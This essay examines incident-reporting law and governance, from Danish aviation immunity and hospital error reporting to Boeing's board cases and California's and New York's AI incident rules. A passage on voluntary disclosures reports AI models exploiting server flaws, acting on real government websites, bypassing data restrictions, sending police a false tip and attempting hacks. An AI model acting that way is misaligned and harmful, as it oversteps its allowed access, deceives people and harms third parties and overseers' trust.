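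SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* describes a Danish law that came into force in August 2001. Pilots and controllers must report incidents and can be fined if they don't. They receive immunity if they report within 72 hours, unless the case involves an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. People can no longer obtain the reports through freedom of information requests, and breaching the reports' confidentiality is an offence.

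The best-known result comes from Naviair, Denmark's air traffic control provider, which received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before. GAIN Working Group E, an international group that promoted safety reporting, also gives a narrower figure that makes the increase look much smaller.

| Type of report | Before the law | After the law | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| All air traffic reports at Naviair | 15 | 980 | The new system covered many minor events that controllers had not reported before |
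| Losses of separation, when aircraft come closer than the rules allow | 15 | 40–50 | This is the fairest comparison, but the numbers are small |
| Pilots' reports to the regulator | Not given | More than 75% higher | Reporting had become compulsory, and the earlier figure may have been unusually low |

Reports rose about 65-fold overall, but reports of losses of separation rose only about threefold. Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003) gives the increase in pilots' reports. If reports halved after 1997 and stayed there until the law changed, a rise of 75% would have brought them to only about 88% of the 1996 figure. So part of the success may have been recovery from the earlier exposure.

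Denmark also changed several things at once. It made reporting compulsory, offered immunity and kept the reports secret, while Naviair hired investigators and told controllers what it had learned from the reports. These figures therefore don't show what immunity alone would have achieved.

There is some evidence that the reports made flying safer. They revealed many cases in which aircraft had nearly strayed onto runways, and the regulator ran a campaign about the problem in autumn 2002. Recorded runway incursions by private pilots peaked at 52 in 2003 and fell to 9 in 2006. Pilots had not simply stopped reporting, since total reports still averaged about 3,700 a year. But the problem was mostly at one airport with a complicated layout, and changes there could also explain the fall.

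### Why better hospital units reported more errors

Amy Edmondson, an organisational researcher, ran into the same difficulty with counts in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996). She studied eight units in two hospitals where a medical team had spent six months recording medication errors, partly by asking staff about them. Well-led units had more recorded errors, though she had expected fewer. Rates ranged from about 2 to 24 errors per 1,000 patient-days.

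Edmondson suspected that staff in the better units were just more willing to talk about mistakes. She sent in an assistant who did not know the error rates or the survey results, and he ranked the units by how openly people discussed errors. His ranking closely matched the ranking by recorded errors.

Eight units is a small sample, and nobody knew how many errors had really occurred. A unit with sicker patients might make more mistakes and so have more reason to discuss them. *Speaking Up in the Operating Room* (2003), Edmondson's later study of surgical teams learning a difficult new heart operation at 16 hospitals, supports her explanation with a different kind of evidence. Nurses and technicians spoke up more when the surgeon explained why their help mattered.

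The number of reports is roughly the number of mistakes multiplied by the chance that someone reports each one. Suppose one unit makes 20 mistakes and reports 80% of them, while another makes 40 and reports 20%. The first files 16 reports and the second 8, so a manager who rewards low numbers will reward the more dangerous unit and discourage the safer one from reporting.

Better equipment can also raise the count. Belgium's air traffic control provider, skeyes, recorded 51 losses of separation in 2023 and 70 in 2025, and attributes the rise to better detection. It may be right, but any organisation could use the same explanation to dismiss a real decline in safety. Distinguishing better detection from a decline in safety requires an outside check, such as radar data or a sample of patients' charts.

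### Peer review and the 2005 Patient Safety Act

Doctors have long met to discuss patients who died or suffered complications, a practice called *peer review*. Nearly every US state has a law that keeps at least some of these discussions out of malpractice lawsuits. Federal courts often don't apply these laws to federal claims such as discrimination.

Congress added national protection for medical error reports in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can collect reports and analysis of errors and send them to a *patient safety organisation*, a government-listed body that studies errors from many hospitals. The material becomes *patient safety work product*, which is confidential and generally can't be obtained or used in court by the hospital's opponents in a lawsuit. The Act makes exceptions, including a narrow one for criminal cases. It also forbids hospitals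 from punishing employees for reporting in good faith.

The Act does not protect medical records, bills or other original records, even if a hospital sends copies to a patient safety organisation. If a nurse gives ten times the correct dose, the patient's lawyer can still obtain the chart and question the nurse, but can't obtain the hospital's later analysis, which might conclude that the pump's display was confusing and that managers had ignored complaints about it.

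### Does legal protection work by itself?

Even after decades of peer review protection, hospitals missed most of the harm they caused. In 2012 the Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared patients' charts with hospitals' incident reports and found that staff had not reported about 86% of the harmful events. In most of these cases, staff had not thought they were supposed to report the event, and a promise of secrecy does not change that. The patients had been in hospital in October 2008, before the rules under the 2005 Act took full effect, so the findings reflect the older protections, not the Act.

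The Inspector General reported in 2019 that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation, and nearly all of those found it valuable. These hospitals were rating a service they had chosen, and their opinion does not show that fewer patients were harmed.

Hudson, in *Drawing the Line*, recommended that the Netherlands copy Denmark's immunity for aviation, but he also listed reasons for silence that immunity doesn't remove. People may fear looking unprofessional, or think that nobody in authority wants to hear the news or that reporting is useless. Hudson cites a study of a petrochemical company whose near-miss reports focused on faulty hardware, while its accidents had more to do with organisation and conflicting goals. Staff had apparently reported the problems they thought someone would fix.

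If employees at an AI lab believe that managers will repair a broken monitor but never delay a launch, the lab may likewise receive plenty of reports about monitors and none about the launch schedule.

The evidence for confidentiality is stronger than the evidence for legal protection alone. The number of error reports in Denmark fell when outsiders gained access to them, and rose when the law restored confidentiality and offered immunity. But the systems that seem to work also have someone who reads the reports, replies to them and changes something as a result.

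### What victims lose

Secrecy can also protect people who deserve to be found out. A hospital might conclude privately that a surgeon is dangerous, keep the surgeon on and tell an injured patient nothing. The usual reply is that the law protects only the hospital's analysis, so the patient can still obtain the facts and hire an expert to interpret them.

This reply is strongest where the records are complete and many experts can read them, as with a surgical chart. It is weaker where a patient doesn't know that anything went wrong, or can't afford an expert to repeat the hospital's work. It would be weaker still for AI, because even if a court ordered a lab to hand over the logs of a model's actions, the lab's own researchers might be the only people who know which of a million lines matter.

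In 2004, Florida voters amended the state constitution to give patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In 2017, the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal Act did not override that right for reports that state law required hospitals to keep.

Hospitals can also tell patients about mistakes without waiting for a lawsuit. In 2001, the University of Michigan's health system began admitting errors and offering compensation. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new claims fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole decline. But admitting errors evidently did not cause the surge in lawsuits that hospital lawyers tend to fear.

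### Why courts resist a general privilege

Companies outside medicine have asked courts to protect their internal criticism under a *self-critical analysis privilege*. The idea goes back to *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), in which a federal judge kept the minutes of a hospital's review meetings from a patient's family. Some trial judges later extended the privilege to other organisations, but federal appeals courts have mostly declined to adopt it.

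Federal courts can recognise new privileges, but they rarely do because each one keeps evidence from a judge or jury. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court refused to protect a university's confidential reviews of a professor who alleged discrimination. The justices noted that Congress had not created such a privilege. They also doubted that exposure would ruin the reviews, since some reviewers might respond by supporting their opinions with specific examples.

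*Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992) is closer to an AI lab's situation. An injured seaman wanted the minutes of his ship's safety committee from before his accident. The Ninth Circuit ruled that he could have them, reasoning that companies will carry out routine safety reviews anyway to avoid accidents and lawsuits.

That explains why a company will hold the meeting, but not why anyone there would speak bluntly or write down what was said. Google kept studying its business while it taught employees to avoid certain words, so a company can continue its reviews and still lose much of their value. But a broad privilege would have let Meta hide its research on teenagers by calling it self-criticism, and judges would have struggled to decide where the protection ended.

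US federal courts have disagreed about whether to protect airline safety reports. After an American Airlines crash near Cali, Colombia, a federal judge in Florida gave limited protection in 1997 to reports that pilots had filed under the airline's safety programme. After a 2006 crash in Lexington, Kentucky, another federal court refused similar protection. Legislatures can settle the question more clearly, because they can specify which documents are protected, set exceptions and require something in return, as Denmark did by making reporting compulsory.

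### California's and New York's rules for AI developers

Lawmakers have now required AI developers to report some incidents. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
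- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The two laws differ more on timing and who receives the report.

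| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| When the clock starts | The developer discovers an incident | The developer determines that one has occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | The same |
| Who receives the report | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
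| Who else may see it | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | Other government bodies, including the state attorney general |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Anonymised annual summary | From January 2027 | From January 2028 |

Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York's governor had proposed California's rule, which gives labs 15 days to report and requires a definite incident. Legislators won a stricter version, which gives labs 72 hours from when they reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The "reasonable belief" standard makes it harder for a lab to delay reporting by never finishing its investigation. It could also make an engineer more careful about writing "I think we lost control of it", since that sentence may start the 72 hours.

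Large developers must send each state risk summaries, normally every three months, and these are also exempt from public records requests. The public does not yet know how many incidents developers have reported, because California's first annual report on incidents is not due until 1 January 2027, according to California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

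The exemptions keep journalists and competitors from obtaining the reports by request, but they offer much less protection than aviation does. California's incident rules, as reproduced by CounselStack, contain no privilege against discovery, so a plaintiff can still ask the company for its own copy. The rules also let state officials send reports to the federal government. Officials must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security, but the list does not include the risk of retaliation. A candid report from Anthropic to California could therefore reach the administration that tried to ban Anthropic's products.

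New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for failing to report or for breaking its own safety framework. IRMI, an insurance publisher, puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Neither state promises leniency to a company that reports its own mistake.

There are good reasons not to copy pilots' immunity exactly for AI companies. A pilot is usually on the plane, and so has a reason to be careful even without the threat of a fine. An AI company can earn billions from a model whose dangers fall mostly on other people. But a state could add to existing whistleblower protections by protecting the individual engineers who write a report, without excusing the company.

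The new laws also leave out most near misses. The US and Danish aviation systems mainly collect reports of events in which nobody was hurt, and their protections exclude accidents. Three of California's four incident categories require actual harm. A model breaking into a server without doing damage may not count, even though regulators could learn more about future accidents from it than from a long policy document.

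### Publishing bad news voluntarily

Some labs have published such cases themselves. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) described Claude exploiting a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form on a real website and getting around restrictions on data. Some of the websites belonged to government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that Claude once sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description.

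Anthropic said that the cases had minimal impact. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. This resembles NASA's removal of names, except that the company under scrutiny decided what to remove. Anthropic had been more open in September about cybersecurity tests in which its models attacked real systems. It released a transcript so that outsiders could do their own analysis, and said that Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions after researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real.

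OpenAI has made similar disclosures. According to IANS, by October both companies had disclosed incidents from 2026 in which their models acted in unintended ways, including attempts to hack other organisations' websites.

These reports gave other labs something to test for, much as an earlier warning could have helped the TWA crew in 1974. They also show that labs sometimes disclose failures despite fear of embarrassment and retaliation. But a lab can publish some kinds of misbehaviour and withhold others, and outsiders have no equivalent of the patients' charts that the Inspector General used to check hospitals. Outsiders also can't rank labs by how many failures they admit, for the same reason that Edmondson couldn't rank hospital units that way.

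Labs' willingness to publish their findings depends largely on how officials treat the labs that do. Anthropic briefed the White House on the October cases and, according to IANS, the White House responded by directing AI companies generally to secure their systems. A rule that applies to every lab doesn't single out the one that disclosed a problem. If officials had instead restricted only Anthropic's models, as they did in June, its competitors would have had a good reason to keep their next findings private.

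## Boeing's board and the missing record on safety

Boeing employees wrote bluntly about the 737 MAX airliner for years, but the company had no regular way of passing their warnings to its directors. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, MCAS, a program Boeing had added to stop the plane from tilting too far upwards, repeatedly forced the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was prone to false readings.

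Shareholders sued the directors in the Delaware Court of Chancery, which specialises in company law. The judge's ruling, *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021), describes in detail what the directors heard. Zurn ruled before any trial, when a judge must accept well-supported allegations as true, so her account is the shareholders' version of events, checked against Boeing's documents.

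### What staff wrote and what directors heard

In 2013 engineers proposed a feature that would detect false readings from the sensor, but managers rejected it because of the cost and the extra pilot training. Another engineer asked in 2015 whether a single sensor failure could trigger MCAS. In November 2016 Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the plane, texted a colleague that MCAS was "running rampant" in a simulator and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. A jury acquitted him of fraud in 2022.

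In summer 2018, a senior manager at the 737 factory wrote that "all my internal warning bells are going off" and admitted being hesitant about putting family on a Boeing plane. When the manager later told a superior that the military had shut down operations over smaller safety problems, the superior replied that the military isn't a profit-making organisation.

Boeing released more than 100 pages of employees' messages in January 2020, after giving them to Congress. One employee wrote that the plane was "designed by clowns, who in turn are supervised by monkeys". Another asked whether a colleague would put their family on a plane whose pilots had trained on the MAX simulator, and both said they would not. Many of the messages were about simulators, not MCAS, and a joke between colleagues is weak evidence of any particular fault. But a director who had seen the messages would have had good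 reason to ask questions.

According to Zurn, none of the employees' complaints reached the board. Middle managers ran the committee that reviewed safety concerns, and it had no link to the directors. When the directors approved the 737 MAX in 2011, none asked how larger engines would affect safety, according to three people at the meeting.

Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive, first wrote to the directors about the Lion Air crash a week after it happened, and told them the fleet was safe. The board first discussed the crash on 23 November, in a call that Muilenburg had described as optional. At a two-day meeting in December, the directors set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February, two weeks before the second crash, they decided to delay any investigation of their own. By then the FAA had estimated that, without a fix, MCAS would cause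 a fatal crash every two or three years. Boeing's own analysis was consistent with that estimate, but managers had not briefed the board on the danger.

### The duty to monitor

Delaware directors have a legal duty to try, in good faith, to learn about serious problems at their company. The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case. Directors breach it if they made no real attempt to set up a reporting system, or if they had one and consciously ignored the information it provided. In both cases, they must have known that they were failing in their duty, so even gross carelessness is not enough. Shareholders sue on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. They must give specific facts showing that the board can't be trusted to decide whether the company should sue.

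Such lawsuits nearly always failed until *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products gave customers listeria, killing three. Inspectors and staff had found increasingly serious problems, but there was no record that the board had ever discussed them, according to Mondaq. Managers reported to the board on operations and chose whether to mention food safety. According to JD Supra, the Delaware Supreme Court considered this inadequate for a risk that was "essential and mission critical" to the business.

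### How the judge read the gaps

Zurn found nearly the same gaps at Boeing. The audit committee dealt with risk, but its written responsibilities did not include aircraft safety, so she inferred that no committee oversaw it. Safety was not a regular agenda item. Boeing's lawyers pointed to slides that called safety an "enduring value" and to updates on the FAA's certification of the plane. Zurn replied that the board had followed certification mainly to see when it could start selling planes.

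The shareholders had obtained more than 44,000 documents before suing. Zurn thought it reasonable to infer that if those documents contained nothing to support the directors on some point, no supporting evidence existed. A board that had discussed safety without keeping minutes would therefore look as if it had never discussed it. For the optional call in November, executives had drafted talking points that explained MCAS and a planned software change. The directors may have asked searching questions about both, but nobody took minutes.

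Zurn also treated a candid email from one director, Arthur Collins, as direct evidence that directors knew what they should have been doing. Five days after the second crash, Collins wrote to David Calhoun, the lead director, to suggest spending a whole board meeting on quality. Collins recalled that he had started every board meeting with product safety at Medtronic, a medical device company where both men had been directors. He also worried that the idea might suggest the board had lost confidence in management.

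Collins's email probably added little to the directors' legal risk, because Zurn said that the missing committee, agenda items and minutes already supported the same inference. A cautious lawyer might still conclude that Collins should have phoned, but the email also did some good. The next month, the board spent more than two hours on the 737 MAX and examined MCAS critically for the first time.

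Zurn allowed the case against the directors to continue but dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers. The two sides settled in November 2021. The directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million, and the settlement included changes to how the board oversees safety. The case never went to trial, so no court decided whether the directors had breached their duty.

### The second Boeing lawsuit

In January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a 737 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug's four bolts to open it for a repair, and had neither replaced the bolts nor recorded removing them. Shareholders sued again. By August 2026, when Zurn dismissed this case in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2026), the board's records were very different from those in the earlier case.

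| | Before the 2019 crash | Before the 2024 accident |
|---|---|---|
| Committee responsible for aircraft safety | None | One that met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024 |
| Safety at board meetings | Often not mentioned | Discussed at every meeting |
| Reports from managers | When the chief executive chose to send them | Regular reports, with serious incidents due within 24 hours where practicable |
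| Employees' concerns | Stopped at middle management | Regular updates to directors on the reporting programme |
| First meeting after the accident | An optional call 25 days after the Lion Air crash | A safety committee meeting within a day |

The shareholders argued that the many reports of manufacturing problems were warnings that the board had ignored. Zurn disagreed, because reports of problems that managers are already addressing may show that a system works. Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley, whose law firm represented Boeing, quote her in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* as accepting Boeing's argument that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, describes the ruling as less favourable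 to shareholders than other recent ones.

Better records protected the directors in court but did not prevent the door plug from coming off the plane. An FAA audit after the accident listed 97 alleged breaches of FAA rules. A month before the accident, directors had learned that employees were filing fewer reports through the company's Speak Up programme than in 2022. As with hospital error reports, the decline could have meant that there were fewer problems or that employees were less willing to report them.

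### Shareholders' right to inspect records

The shareholders in both cases got their documents under section 220 of Delaware's company law, which lets a shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected mismanagement, inspect some of a company's records before suing. Those records can supply the specific facts that a lawsuit will probably need to reach discovery.

The right originally covered mainly formal documents, such as minutes. Cooley's *Delaware Amends Section 220* (2025) describes how courts steadily extended it to emails and other messages. According to Perkins Coie (2025), they did so mainly when the formal documents were not enough for the shareholder's purpose.

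Delaware reversed much of this in March 2025. The Delaware Code now has a fixed list of records that shareholders can inspect, including board minutes and papers given to directors "in connection with actions taken" by the board. A court can order more in two situations:

- If the company has no minutes, the court can order it to hand over their "functional equivalent", which might include emails.
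- If the shareholder shows a "compelling need", the court can order specific other records, but only on clear and convincing evidence that they are essential.

Cooley questions whether courts will eventually apply the second exception so often that the rule has little effect. For now, shareholders would find it harder to get an email like Collins's before suing, though they could still request it in discovery if their case reached that stage. The phrase "actions taken" also leaves some doubt about safety briefings. If directors listen to a briefing and decide nothing, a company could argue that the briefing slides are not on the list.

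### What a tidy record leaves out

Corporate lawyers mostly draw the same practical lesson from the two cases. After the first, the law firm Weil Gotshal advised boards to document their oversight in a form they can show to shareholders (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021). After the second, Debevoise recommended that boards keep records, made at the time, showing that directors engaged with the risks they heard about (*Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims*, 2026).

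This is good advice, and it gives companies a strong reason to put some of their safety oversight in writing. But minutes can show that directors were engaged without recording what worried them most.

Doubts can also disappear before a paper reaches the board. Boeing's safety analysis found that an MCAS failure could be catastrophic if a pilot took more than ten seconds to recognise it and respond. But it assumed pilots would react within four seconds, and so concluded that a dangerous event was almost inconceivable. An accurate one-line summary of that conclusion would have reassured the directors, but they needed to know about the four-second assumption and whether anyone at Boeing thought it was wrong.

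The 2025 amendments may make this worse. Shareholders can get minutes and board papers more easily than emails, so a nervous company has a reason to keep the formal papers bland and discuss its doubts elsewhere. The best protection is probably to record each doubt together with what the directors did about it, so that their successors can also learn what the problem was.

### Who hears about safety at Anthropic and OpenAI

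Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) confirms that the company is incorporated in Delaware. OpenAI's operating company is also incorporated there. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh a public mission against shareholders' profits. Each also has a second body that hears about safety.

At Anthropic, this body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five trustees. It holds special shares that let it elect a gradually increasing number of directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). At OpenAI, this body is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the operating company.

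| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules | Responsible Scaling Policy | Preparedness Framework |
| Who decides whether a model is safe enough | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| What staff must write | Under the 2024 version, reports on dangerous capabilities and safeguards; more recently, periodic risk reports | Under the 2025 version, reports on capabilities and safeguards |
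| Who oversees the decision | The board and the Trust | The operating company's board and the Foundation's committee |
| What the second body can do | Elect directors, and ask for outside review of risk reports | Require safety measures, including stopping a release |

Both companies are in a much better position than Boeing was in 2018, because they have named people who must write about safety and bodies that must hear about it. One rule in Anthropic's 2024 policy was especially useful because it let directors see who disagreed. Before going ahead with certain decisions, the chief executive had to send the board and the Trust a report and the staff feedback on it. SB 53's required quarterly briefings give directors a separate source of information, but the law does not specify what their minutes must include.

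Even if Anthropic's Trust receives information, it doesn't have the final say. Mowshowitz notes that the company's founders and employees can together overrule it, and he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

Shareholders also probably can't use section 220 to inspect the second bodies' notes. The section covers a company's own records and some records of subsidiaries it controls. The Trust is not Anthropic's subsidiary, and the OpenAI Foundation is above the operating company. Trustees and committee members can speak a little more freely as a result. But if the main board leaves safety to them and minutes almost nothing itself, its own record on safety could start to look like Boeing's.

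US securities rules require a listed company to describe its board's role in overseeing risk, so investors learn which committee has the job but not what the safety team told it. Going public may matter more because it expands who can request company records, since anyone who buys a share gains the right to do so for a proper purpose.

### Where the comparison is uncertain

No Delaware court appears to have decided how the duty to monitor applies to the safety of AI models. Aircraft and ice cream both have detailed safety rules, and Zurn distinguished sharply in her 2026 ruling between breaking the law and taking business risks. "Business risks are shades of gray," she wrote, whereas legal compliance is "black and white". Few laws forbid a company from training a model it may be unable to control. A court might decide that this danger is as central to an AI lab as the safety of its planes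 is to Boeing, or it might treat the decision to train such a model as a business risk and leave it to the directors. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make the first outcome somewhat more likely, since a lab can now break the law by misreporting its risks.

The duty also exists to protect the company. Zurn acknowledged that the main victims of the crashes were the dead and their families, but the lawsuit was about Boeing's losses. An AI accident could do enormous damage to outsiders while costing the lab relatively little, and those outsiders could not sue the directors for poor oversight. Anthropic says that its legal form does not make directors directly accountable to the public. The OpenAI Foundation has no shareholders, so the attorneys general of Delaware and California are mainly responsible for supervising it.

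Directors don't have to wait for courts to settle this. The Delaware Code gives them a much broader right to inspect company records than shareholders have, covering any that are reasonably related to their role. An Anthropic director who finds a risk report suspiciously free of problems can ask for the test results and the staff's comments on the draft, rather than rely on an executive's screenshots as OpenAI's directors did in 2023.
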